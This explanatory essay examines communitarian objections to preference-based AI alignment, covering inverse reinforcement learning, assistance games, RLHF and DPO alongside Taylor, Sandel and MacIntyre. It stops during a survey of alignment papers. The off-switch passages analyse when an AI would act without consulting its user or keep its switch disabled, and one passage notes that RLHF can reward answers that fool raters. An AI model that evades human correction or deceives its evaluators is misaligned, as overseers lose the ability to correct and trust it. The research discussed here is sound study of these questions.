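# Communitarian objections to individual preferences as the target of AI alignment

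## How does an AI learn what a person prefers?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Values are hard to write into a computer program, so much of the field works with preferences instead. In this literature, a preference is a judgement that ranks one option or outcome above another. The usual plan is to find out what a person prefers, express it as a numerical score, and build a machine whose actions score well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approach dominates both the theory and the practice of alignment, and criticizes it.

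Communitarians, an older kind of critic, hold that communities and traditions partly constitute persons and their values, and that moral reasoning must start from there. If they are right, a machine that starts from an individual's preferences starts too late, because shared life has already produced those preferences. How much this objection undermines alignment research depends on what the methods assume about the person.

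### From choices to a reward function

A singer can go to her amateur choir's Thursday evening rehearsals or stay at home. If she goes, an observer may infer that she prefers going. Economists call a preference inferred from behavior a revealed preference.

Rational choice theory uses representation theorems to turn rankings into numbers. The most famous is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose that a person's preferences obey certain axioms: she can compare any two options, her preferences never form a cycle, and she treats gambles consistently. Then some rule, which economists call a utility function, gives each outcome a number such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected number. Her choices between gambles determine what the numbers mean. If a rehearsal is worth 1 to the singer, an evening at home 0 and dinner with friends 0.6, then she is indifferent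 between dinner for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the rehearsal and a 40% chance of the evening at home. AI researchers more often speak of a reward function, which gives a number to each state of the world or to each action in a state, and they usually add up the rewards over time.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches, largely by trial and error, for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour maximises the reward or comes close. The main difficulty, as Ng and Russell saw, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives every outcome the same number fits anything a person could do, since no course of action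 then beats any other. As a rule of thumb, they proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour outdoes the alternatives by the widest margin.

People also make mistakes. The singer will sometimes stay at home on an evening when she would have been happier at rehearsal, and a strict version of the assumption would have no room for this. The most common repair is a model of noisy choice, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality:

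P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, U(c) is the expected utility of that choice, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose the rehearsal is worth 1 and staying home is worth 0. At β = 1, the two options have weights of exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0) = 1, so she goes to rehearsal on 2.72/3.72 = 73% of Thursdays. At β = 0 she goes 50% of the time, and at β = 5 she goes 99% of the time.

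A machine that learns from her uses the formula in reverse, to infer her preferences from her choices. Suppose it sets β to 1 and starts out thinking it equally likely that the rehearsal is better by one unit and that home is better by one unit. The probability it gives to the rehearsal being better should rise to 73% after she attends one rehearsal, and to 95% after she attends three in a row.

Attendance on 73% of Thursdays fits a gap of 1 between the options with β = 1 as well as it fits a gap of 0.1 with β = 10. The designer must therefore assume how reliably people choose (β) before the machine can learn how much they care. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that human errors are often systematic, as when the wording of a question sways the answer, and that random noise is a poor model of such errors. Even an observer with a perfect model of error might not be able to learn a person's values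 from their choices.

### The assistance game

Even if a machine correctly infers what a person prefers, it is not obvious what it should do with the result. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot that sees someone go for coffee every morning should help her get coffee, not come to want coffee for itself. They also criticize the passive set-up, in which the person acts as if no machine were there. Someone who wants help will explain, demonstrate and answer questions, which teaches a machine more than watching her make coffee efficiently.

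Their alternative puts the person and the machine into a game with a single payoff. They named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and most later authors call it an assistance game. It has these components:

- A set of states S, the ways the world can be.
- Two sets of actions, one for the person (H) and one for the machine (R).
- A transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both players' actions.
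- A reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, on both actions and on parameters θ. Both players receive the same reward. θ encodes what the person cares about, and the definition describes it as static.
- A distribution P₀ over the first state and θ. Both players know it, and it serves as the machine's prior, meaning the probabilities that it gives to different values of θ before the person has done anything.
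- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a random draw from P₀ that sets the first state and θ, which represents what the person wants. Only the person sees θ, but both she and the machine see the state and each other's actions at every step. Her preferences are therefore the only thing she knows that the machine does not, and her behaviour is its main evidence of them.

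Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She moves first and can make two items in total. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If only her own items counted, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that treats the two staples as an expert demonstration will infer only that θ is below a half. It will act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. When each player responds as well as possible to the other, she makes one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The shared reward gives her a reason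 to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the best pair of strategies needs to depend only on the current state and the machine's current belief about θ. The machine doesn't need to retain anything else about the person from their past interactions.

### Why uncertainty makes the machine ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same group, uses a simplified version to study when a machine will let a person overrule it. The robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the person. It can take the action, propose it and wait while she decides whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

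Suppose a singer has an AI assistant that manages her calendar, and she is invited to dinner. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that accepting would be worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Accepting on her behalf has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and ignoring the invitation has a value of 0. If the assistant asks her first, and she says yes only when the dinner is good for her, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than accepting without asking.

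The advantage of asking depends on the assistant's doubt about what she wants and on her competence. An assistant that is certain the dinner is worth 10 gets 10 whether it asks or not. If it also expects her to answer wrongly one time in ten, asking brings only 9, so it will accept without asking her. With the original 60–40 estimate, asking beats accepting outright as long as she judges correctly more than 60% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler on board. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person is only partly rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

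So the AI in these models defers to the person because she is an authority on a question that already has an answer. When the singer says no to the dinner, her reply is evidence about that answer, θ.

### Comparisons from many raters

Chatbot builders have mostly used a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on comparisons made by many paid people instead of observations of one person's behavior. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used every pairwise comparison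 in these rankings (36 in a ranking of nine) to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

The bridge from comparisons to numbers is the noisy-choice formula again, in the two-option form that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. With r for the reward and β set to 1, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

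P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 70% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is about 0.85. The gap would be the same if a single rater saw the pair many times and chose A 70% of the time, so the formula does not distinguish disagreement among raters from one rater's indecision.

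Disagreement is common in practice. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they consider high for such a complex task. The contractors were told to infer what the user who wrote the prompt had intended, rather than judge by their own preferences, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have guessed wrong. They also say that InstructGPT learned what a small circle wanted, chiefly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and they don't claim that it learned the values of humanity at large.

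In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a method of the same name that needs no separate reward model. They start from a known result about the last stage of RLHF. For any reward function and any strength of the drift penalty, an exact formula gives the best language model by scaling the starting model's probability for each answer up or down according to the answer's reward. The formula can be reversed, so the change in an answer's probability since the start of training gives its reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and adjusting most where the model has the order wrong. In tests on models of up to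 6 billion parameters, they found that this matched or beat standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

The method reduces the engineering work but models the rater in the same way, since it still assumes that a hidden reward function generated the comparisons.

### What developers use and what is still theory

Comparison-based training is used in products, while assistance games have so far stayed mostly in research. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call pretraining, followed by imitation of good answers and then RLHF "or its variants", the dominant paradigm for general AI assistants. In one variant, a language model replaces the human raters for some purposes and compares answers using a written rubric. The leading laboratories may well have changed their methods since 2025.

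Laidlaw and colleagues favor assistance games over RLHF. Raters in RLHF usually judge one reply at a time, and a clarifying question rarely looks like the best reply, so the training discourages questions. Raters also reward bad answers that fool them. In an assistance game, the machine's score depends on what the person really wants, which removes that incentive to deceive. Assistance games have been hard to compute, and earlier experiments used small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft game in which an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Human players rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The researchers leave language models to future work.

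Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat a conversation as an assistance game in which the agent asks a question only if the expected benefit of the answer, minus the burden of asking, exceeds the value of acting at once. Solving this game exactly is infeasible, so they have a language model propose and weigh guesses about what the user wants. On a test of household planning, their agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained specifically to ask for clarification, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. However, language models played the users in this test.

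Ten years after assistance games were defined, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) laid basic theoretical groundwork in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. The algorithms guarantee about 63% of the reward of the best possible joint strategy in the long run, and the paper shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

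### What θ takes for granted

The assistance game is still more useful than RLHF for examining the dispute with communitarians, because defining the game requires deciding where the preferences are. In RLHF, developers make the same decisions implicitly when they instruct raters and fit a reward model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues charge that alignment with a person's reward function treats preferences as "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". Some of that charge is debatable, but three properties of θ follow from the standard definition of the game.

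The game has a single human player, H, and θ represents her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest in the off-switch paper that H could, at the extreme, stand for the whole human race, but this treats humanity as a single decision-maker with one utility function. RLHF uses judgments from many people but fits one reward function to all of them.

The person's reward function also exists before the interaction, because θ is drawn from P₀ before either player moves. After that, it only has to be discovered. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) loosens this assumption a little. The person does not yet know her own reward function and learns it by trying things, while the machine watches what she tries. This is more realistic, but the function still exists before she discovers it.

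In the standard game, θ also stays fixed during play. The value the singer places on rehearsals is settled before the assistant handles her first invitation, and it is the same after the assistant has spent a year filling and clearing her Thursdays. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ differ from one round to the next, but they require the whole sequence to be settled before the first round, so nothing the assistant does in one round can change what the person wants in the next. They prove fundamental limits on how well any assistant can learn to help when each preference may depend on earlier rounds. Their guarantees therefore don't cover preferences that the assistant helps to change.

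## What do communitarians object to in theories that start from the individual?

The communitarian case began as an argument about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that a government's main task is to secure and fairly distribute the liberties and resources that people need to lead the lives they choose. Alasdair MacIntyre, Michael Sandel, Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer wrote the best-known replies, mostly in the late 1970s and the 1980s. They thought that liberals had misdescribed the person who chooses. In this debate, "liberal" means anyone who gives priority to the individual's freedom to choose a way of life, including many people who vote conservative.

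The four never formed a school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism*, other people, usually critics, called them communitarians, and none of them offered a communitarian system to replace liberalism. MacIntyre denied being a communitarian, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. So there is no single communitarian doctrine to compare with the assistance game. There are several arguments with different premises, and a reader can accept one and reject another.

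### The society behind the free chooser

Taylor wrote "Atomism" (1979) against theories that treat individual rights as basic and obligations to society as secondary, binding only on people who have consented or who stand to gain. His main target was the libertarian Robert Nozick. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People claim a right to choose their own way of life because human beings have capacities that deserve respect, such as forming convictions and directing their own lives. Nobody claims this right for a stone.
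2. Anyone who thinks that a capacity deserves respect must also think it good that people develop it.
3. People develop these particular capacities only in a certain kind of society.
4. So anyone who claims the right also has an obligation to help sustain that kind of society.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. To choose her own religion or career, a person has to know of alternatives and see herself as entitled to choose among them. Taylor thinks she owes both to a whole civilization, including its law courts, universities, newspapers and orchestras. A libertarian might answer that a good family is enough. Taylor replies that families can raise children to be independent only because they too live in such a civilization.

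A libertarian can resist the argument, but each way of doing so has a drawback. One way is to reject the first premise and base rights on the ability to feel pain, which doesn't depend on civilization. That protects people from cruelty but gives no special reason to protect their freedom to choose. The second premise is easier to resist, because respecting something can also mean leaving it alone. For example, someone can respect a hermit's devotion without having a duty to help others become hermits.

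Even if every premise holds, Taylor's argument establishes an obligation only to the kind of society that teaches people to think and choose for themselves, so it gives a village or a church no general power over its members. Taylor feared that atomism, the view that people are self-sufficient outside society, would weaken liberal societies from within. The charge of atomism also fits Nozick better than Rawls. The last part of *A Theory of Justice*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes few readers reached, deals at length with the social conditions under which people come to care about justice.

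"Atomism" is also about the capacity to choose, and says much less about where particular choices come from. A society might give the choir singer her independence of mind without influencing whether she likes Brahms.

### Strong evaluation

Taylor's "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) distinguishes two kinds of views that people hold about their own desires.

Suppose the singer is tired and would like to stay home, but would also enjoy the rehearsal. She asks herself which she wants more, which Taylor calls weak evaluation. Now suppose she wants to stay home because the conductor has given a newcomer a solo, and her absence would make the newcomer's evening go badly. She notices this and finds it petty. Taylor calls this strong evaluation, because she is judging the desire's worth rather than its strength.

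He distinguishes weak from strong evaluation with two tests. The first is whether wanting something is enough to make it good. In weak evaluation it is, at least until a better option appears. In strong evaluation it isn't, so the singer can feel her spite keenly and still think it gives her no good reason to stay away. The second test is why the alternatives conflict. Rest and singing conflict only because she can't do both on Thursday, and a second rehearsal on Friday would solve that. Rescheduling wouldn't let her be generous to the newcomer and also act on her spite, because people understand generosity partly by its contrast with pettiness, and choosing one means rejecting the other.

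Taylor calls someone who asks only which desire is stronger a simple weigher. A simple weigher can calculate, but lacks the vocabulary (noble and base, brave and cowardly) that other people use to say what kind of person they want to be. Taylor thinks almost everything distinctive about human life depends on this vocabulary. That may be too strong, because plenty of people live decently without being very articulate about their values. He also holds that the words people use for a desire partly shape it. If the singer comes to see her spite as self-respect, she will feel it differently, and she may be wrong to see it that way. So on Taylor's view, a person can be mistaken about her own values even when she reports them sincerely.

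The noisy-choice formula shows why this might matter when a machine infers what she values from her behavior. If the rehearsal has a value of 1, the pull of staying home out of spite is 0.8, and β is 1, she attends on 55% of Thursdays. If the spite grows to 1.5, she attends on 38%. An observer who fits a reward function to her attendance will conclude that she has come to value evenings at home, but the singer would say that she has been giving in to something she despises. A designer could program the machine to treat spite as a source of error, but would then have to decide in advance which of her desires count, and the formula provides no way to decide that.

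Taylor brings community into the singer's case through language, since people learn words such as "petty" from others and share them. In *Sources of the Self* (1989) he goes further and argues that a person's social world supplies her sense of what is higher and lower, including goods that have a claim on her whatever she prefers.

### Sandel and the unencumbered self

Rawls asked readers to imagine choosing the principles of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, strong or weak, or even what they would care about. He called this the original position, and he argued that people in it would choose two principles. Everyone would have the same basic liberties, and social and economic inequalities would be acceptable only if they benefited the least advantaged. He called this limit on inequality the difference principle.

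Sandel asked what people would have to be like for this exercise to tell them anything. He set out his answer in a book, *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), and more briefly in a 1984 essay that Farrelly (2004) reprinted in *Contemporary Political Theory*. The exercise assumes, he argued, a self that stands behind all its aims and could exchange any of them without becoming someone else. He called it the unencumbered self. What matters most about such a self is its ability to choose, and no particular choice could be essential to it. His main argument has three steps:

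1. Principles of justice can come before every view of the good life only if the self comes before its own ends.
2. If the self comes before its ends, none of its attachments partly make it who it is.
3. But people do have such attachments. Some loyalties bind them partly because living by those loyalties is inseparable from understanding themselves as the particular people they are, as members of this family or citizens of this republic.

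So justice cannot come first in the way Rawls claimed. Sandel wrote that a person incapable of such attachments would not be ideally free, but "wholly without character, without moral depth". He also distinguished two kinds of community. Unencumbered selves can cooperate, as people do when they join a club because it suits them, but they cannot belong to a constitutive community, which engages its members' identity as well as their interests. A choir could be either kind for a singer, depending on whether belonging to it is part of the singer's identity.

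Sandel also argues that Rawls's difference principle is open to the objection Rawls made against utilitarianism. Rawls held that nobody deserves her talents, since they are a matter of luck, and that people should therefore treat talents as a common asset whose rewards they share. Sandel replied that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. If a person has a talent by luck, her society has it by luck too, so it is unclear why society should have the better claim to it. Sharing makes sense among people who already owe one another something, but the unencumbered self has no such ties. Without them, the difference principle uses some people as means to other people's ends, which is what Rawls accused utilitarians of doing.

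A Rawlsian can reply that citizens already take part in one scheme of cooperation, without which most talents would earn very little, and that this cooperation determines who should share with whom. The reply requires no deep common identity. Sandel may have a stronger case that cooperation alone is not enough to motivate people to share.

The first premise of the main argument has drawn the most criticism. In *Reassessing the Self*, Barman and Panda (2025) defend Rawls by arguing that Sandel confuses the original position with an account of real persons. Rawls made a similar point in 1985, comparing reasoning from the original position to playing Monopoly, which people can do without believing they are landlords. On this reading, the original position keeps bias out of an argument about fairness, and people with deep attachments can use it as well as anyone.

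The assistance game is open to the same objection and has the same defense. A random draw at the start sets θ, which encodes the human player's values, and she is the same H whichever θ is drawn. That looks very much like an unencumbered self. But the draw represents what the machine doesn't know, and a designer can use it without believing that people get their values at random. Any harm would have to come from how the game handles those values after the draw.

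### MacIntyre on moral talk without a tradition

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre begins by observing that modern moral arguments never seem to end. People who disagree about war, abortion or taxation each reason correctly from their own premises. One side may start from rights and the other from welfare, or one from desert and the other from need, and they share no standard for weighing these premises against each other.

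His explanation is historical. In the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, moral rules told people how to get from what they are like when left to themselves to what they could become if they fulfilled their purpose. The rules could therefore be right or wrong as a matter of fact, just as anyone who knows what a watch is for can tell a good watch from a bad one. Enlightenment philosophers gave up the idea of a human purpose but kept the rules, which they then tried to derive from reason alone or from human desires. MacIntyre argues that they were bound to fail because the rules had been meant to correct human desires.

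MacIntyre thinks the culture that remains works as emotivists say it does. Philosophers such as A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson developed emotivism, the theory that a moral judgment expresses the speaker's attitude and serves to get others to share it. On this theory, calling something good roughly means "I approve of this; do so as well". MacIntyre rejects this as a theory of what moral words mean, because people who call a war unjust intend to state a fact that anyone should accept. But he believes it describes fairly accurately how people now use moral words, which is to make arbitrary choices sound objective and to get others to go along with them. If he is right, it is hard to distinguish persuading people from manipulating them.

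MacIntyre describes the manager as one of the typical figures of this culture, someone who takes ends as given and looks only for effective means. An assistant that takes θ as given, and asks only how to serve it, does much the same job. It would also treat "I'd enjoy dinner with friends" and "it would be wrong to let the choir down" as two pieces of evidence about one reward function. An emotivist would see no problem with this, because both sentences express preferences anyway. MacIntyre would reply that the second sentence is a claim that may be true or false, and that we could ask the singer to defend it.

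His diagnosis is more persuasive than his explanation. An argument can have an answer even if people cannot settle it, and societies with a shared idea of human purpose also had moral quarrels, some of them bloody. He proposed to rebuild moral reasoning within communities that share practices, which are cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that a local community whose members simply fill the roles they are given seems ill suited to large industrial societies full of conflict. His complaint about unsupported moral talk might still be right even if his remedy fails.

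### Five separate claims

These arguments contain at least five claims about individuals and their communities:

- Identity: some attachments partly make people who they are.
- Meaning: acts and values are intelligible only through shared concepts and norms.
- Origin: society forms people's preferences.
- Shared goods: some goods belong to no individual.
- Authority: a community's standards can outrank a member's wishes.

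Sandel's argument is mainly about identity. Taylor's account of strong evaluation and MacIntyre's diagnosis mostly concern meaning. "Atomism" comes closest to addressing origin, although it is about the capacity to choose. Taylor and MacIntyre both defend shared goods, the latter through his account of practices. Several of the arguments also bear on authority. None of these claims entails the next, so a reader can accept the first without accepting the last.

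A mother's attachment to her newborn may be as much a part of who she is as anything. If biology explained it entirely, the claim about identity would still hold for her, but understanding her attachment would not require shared concepts or norms. Taylor would object that human attachments always involve some interpretation, but he would need a further argument to show that.

Even if an action gets its meaning from society, the desire behind it may not come from society. An observer needs the concepts of a musical tradition to see that the singer is holding the alto line against the sopranos and not just making noise. But her delight in harmony could still be inborn, in which case society made the option available without creating her wish to take it.

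Society also forms many preferences for things that are not shared in any interesting sense. For example, an advertising campaign can make a man want a larger television to watch by himself.

In practice, the most important step in the argument is from the claim that a group shares a good to the claim that the group has authority over its members. The sound of a forty-person choir doesn't belong to any one singer. If a singer leaves, everyone loses something, and perhaps she should give notice before the concert. But it doesn't follow that the choir may make her stay, or that her calendar assistant should refuse when she asks it to decline rehearsals.

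A loyalty does not gain authority over people just by being part of their identity. A man brought up in a family feud may find that loyalty to his clan shapes everything he is, and he may wish that it didn't. An argument that moves from facts about people to a duty to obey needs a moral premise. The premise in "Atomism" is that a capacity worth respecting is also worth developing. Sandel needs the premise that loyalties which make people who they are have a moral claim on them.

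Liberals accept a mild form of authority. Traffic law overrides the wishes of a driver in a hurry, and liberals can justify this by the harm it prevents or by the consent of the governed. But they resist the idea that membership in a community can by itself bind someone, even when no harm is at stake and she has not agreed.

### What liberals replied

In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka more or less accepted the communitarian claim about meaning, agreeing that things have worth for people only insofar as their culture gives them significance. His liberalism also didn't depend on a self without attachments. What matters to liberals, he argued, is that people can examine and revise their ends, and that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination".

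Kymlicka is concerned with what happens when an attachment goes wrong. A woman in whose tradition a good wife obeys her husband has a vital interest in being able to question that tradition, even if she never does. Questioning it does not require her to set aside all of her ends at once. Someone who wonders whether to leave her church compares her present life with another that would have its own attachments, and she judges both using commitments that she isn't questioning at the moment. Nor does she have to be choosing all the time. Communitarians had mocked the idea of constant choice with some justification, since nobody chooses her parents, and a marriage would not last if the partners reconsidered every morning whether to trust each other.

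Kymlicka holds that no end is exempt from revision, so communitarians could refute him with a single attachment that someone could not revise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives candidates such as a child's bond with its mother and an Inuit person's identity as an Inuit. People plausibly cannot simply drop these attachments, but they can revise an attachment without dropping it. For example, a daughter who cannot stop loving her mother can still change her mind about what she owes her.

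Sandel allowed in the 1984 essay that a person can reflect on her history and so gain some distance from it, though the distance is "always precarious and provisional" and she never reaches a point outside that history. Kymlicka could accept nearly all of this. The two still disagree about whether some ends are beyond question and how much people lose by questioning them, and both disagreements are partly matters for psychology.

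Amy Gutmann's "Communitarian Critics of Liberalism" (1985) argues against the communitarians on different grounds. Matravers and Pike (2003), in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*, summarize her main replies. If people take part of their identity from the values of their community, and their community is a constitutional democracy, then a commitment to liberal justice is part of who they are. A communitarian who rejects liberalism in such a country is rejecting his own community's values. Gutmann calls the unencumbered self "the encumbrance of our modern social condition". She replies to MacIntyre that modern democracies, unlike ancient cities, face the question of how people with different ideas of the good life can live together, and that liberal justice is an answer to it.

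The first reply works only where liberal values already prevail. A citizen of a theocracy could use the same reasoning to defend theocracy. The reply is best read as a challenge to communitarians, who must either accept whatever their community values or explain which standard lets them criticize it. Gutmann also concedes one real conflict. Sandel holds that a community can fix people's identities so firmly that they cannot stand back and see the value of justice, and liberals must deny this. On most other points, she thinks communitarian values can supplement liberal ones, for example by giving governments a reason to avoid breaking up local communities.

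A broader reply is that none of this settles a political question. Even if Sandel is right about the self and liberals have justified their politics badly, people would still have good reasons to want freedom of speech and fair trials, if only because liberal rights tend to make countries safer and more stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides had misconceived the debate, and both had tired of it by the early 1990s. Liberals thought they needed an irrefutable theory of the self, and communitarians thought that refuting the theory would defeat liberal politics.

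### What Taylor and Sandel granted

Taylor had largely accepted that point by 1989. In "Cross-Purposes", an essay about the debate, he separated questions of ontology from questions of advocacy. Ontological questions are about what explains social life. Atomists explain it by the psychology of individuals, while holists think the explanation also needs the social context. Questions of advocacy are about whether people should support more individual freedom or more collective control. Taylor held that people can combine these positions in any way. Nozick was an atomist who favored individual freedom, and Marx was a holist who favored collective control. But Wilhelm von Humboldt was a holist who strongly defended individual freedom, and the behaviorist B. F. Skinner was an atomist who wanted to engineer a society.

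Taylor still thought that ontology mattered, because it affects which political arrangements could work. Every free society depends on its members' willingness to make sacrifices, such as paying taxes. He doubted that enough citizens would be willing if they saw their society only as a tool for private purposes. He pointed to Americans' anger over the Watergate scandal, which enlightened self-interest does not explain very well, since few of them had lost anything by it. As Matravers and Pike present it, the essay leaves open how much citizen participation a free society needs. It is meant to show liberals that they can also be holists.

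In the 1984 essay, Sandel imagined a critic who grants that families and friends may have constitutive ties but finds talk of national community sinister. He called this a challenging reply and admitted that the nation had proved too vast to sustain the shared self-understanding that such a community needs, except at extraordinary moments such as war. But he answered that a liberal state still depends on that kind of solidarity. The welfare state asks citizens to share one another's burdens while teaching them to think of themselves as independent holders of rights. He thought this explained why they felt more entangled with one another but less attached.

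Sandel later sought to distance himself further from the communitarian movement, which his first book had helped to start, according to *Public Philosophy*, Commonweal's review of his essays. In the second edition of that book (1998), he refused to defend the idea that rights should rest on whatever values prevail in a community at a given time. This is the crudest version of the claim about authority, and he is the critic liberals most often accuse of holding it. Sandel (1997), in *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic*, argues instead from civic republicanism, a tradition in which being free means taking part in self-government. On this view, citizens need certain virtues, such as knowledge of public affairs and a sense of belonging, and a government that stays neutral about character will not help them acquire these. Dagger (1999), in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*,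 replied that Sandel was still endangering liberal principles he relied on himself, above all when he attacked the unencumbered self and appealed to obligations of membership.

### Neither side defends satisfying preferences

Even if the liberals won most of these exchanges, builders of preference-based AI can't use much of their defense, because Rawls did not think that a just society gives people what they want in proportion to how much they want it. Kymlicka illustrates this with expensive tastes in a 1989 essay that Farrelly also reprinted. Under Rawls's principles, someone who has come to love champagne has no claim to more money than someone who is happy with beer, however intense the craving. Rawls held people responsible for their ends and objected to treating citizens as "passive carriers of desires".

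As Kymlicka reads him, Rawls also expects preferences to change, and welcomes it. The state must not justify its policies by ranking ways of life, but it has no duty to keep them all equally popular. Free speech and free association let people compare ways of life, and the worthless ones tend to lose followers. Kymlicka admitted that liberals take the culture that makes this comparison possible too much for granted, but he accused communitarians of assuming that anything social must be the state's responsibility.

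Both sides in the debate describe a person who can ask whether she should want what she wants. They disagree about how far she can take that question and how much her community should influence the answer. In the standard assistance game, she never asks it, because her preferences, represented by θ, are fixed before her first move.

The argument that a theory of the self settles no political question is also a weaker defense for designers than for governments. A country can protect free speech while its citizens disagree about what a self is, because the right works the same way whoever is correct. The designer of an assistance game can't define θ without taking a position on what a self is. If that position is wrong, the machine will misinterpret the person it is meant to help.

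## Does preference-based alignment assume isolated individuals?

Critics often say that alignment research treats people as separate bundles of wants with no ties to one another, which is close to what Taylor called atomism. That might be true of how researchers work, of the mathematics they use, or of both. The two claims need separate evidence, because a formula can allow for social ties that researchers leave out when they use it.

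### What 94 alignment papers assume

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked at how researchers work. They started with four papers that have more than 1,000 citations each: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), two Anthropic papers on training a helpful and harmless assistant, and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. They then searched for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four and found 576. They sorted the results by number of citations, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94, partly because they lacked time to read more.

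Two of the study's five annotators, all of them co-authors, read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. Most questions had two opposed answers, with "not applicable" as a third option. For one question, the annotators judged whether a paper treats values as preferences revealed by behavior or as principles, such as truth or human rights. For another, they judged whether its account of values is thin or thick, terms the team took from anthropology. A thick account describes a value as part of a particular society's life, so that a reader can see what it means to the people who hold it, while a thin account treats the value only as something to calculate with. The team had expected papers on value alignment to explain what values are, and added a question about this only after a first reading showed how few did.

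The table gives the most relevant results, with the rate at which two annotators gave the same answer and the statistic kappa, which corrects that rate for chance.

| Question | Result | Same answer | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are values measurable? | 90% yes | 88.8% | 0.541 |
| Preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 85.5% | 0.467 |
| Does the method maximize utility? | 87% yes | 84.2% | 0.365 |
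| Does the paper say whose values? | 91% name no specific group | 80.1% | 0.302 |
| Does the paper define values? | 79% no | 75.1% | 0.221 |
| Thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 52.8% | 0.239 |
| Static or dynamic? | 53% static | 51.0% | 0.133 |
| Individual or collective? | "most" individual, no figure given | 60.8% | 0.028 |

Many of the papers use "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably. According to Smart and colleagues, most look for values in single users' exchanges with a language model, or in exchanges between models, rather than in what societies already practice. They mention one exception, which worked with groups of four or five people. Some papers use no human input and rely instead on language models or simulated people, on the grounds that human raters are slow, expensive or unreliable.

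Some of these figures follow from the choice of papers. A sample of papers that cite the founding work on RLHF will contain many references to preferences, and Smart and colleagues themselves call the 87% unsurprising, since maximizing a reward is part of RLHF. They also took Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique as one of their starting points, so the two works are not independent evidence. The sample also stops in 2024.

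### Where the annotators disagreed

The annotators had most trouble with the questions closest to the charge of atomism. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

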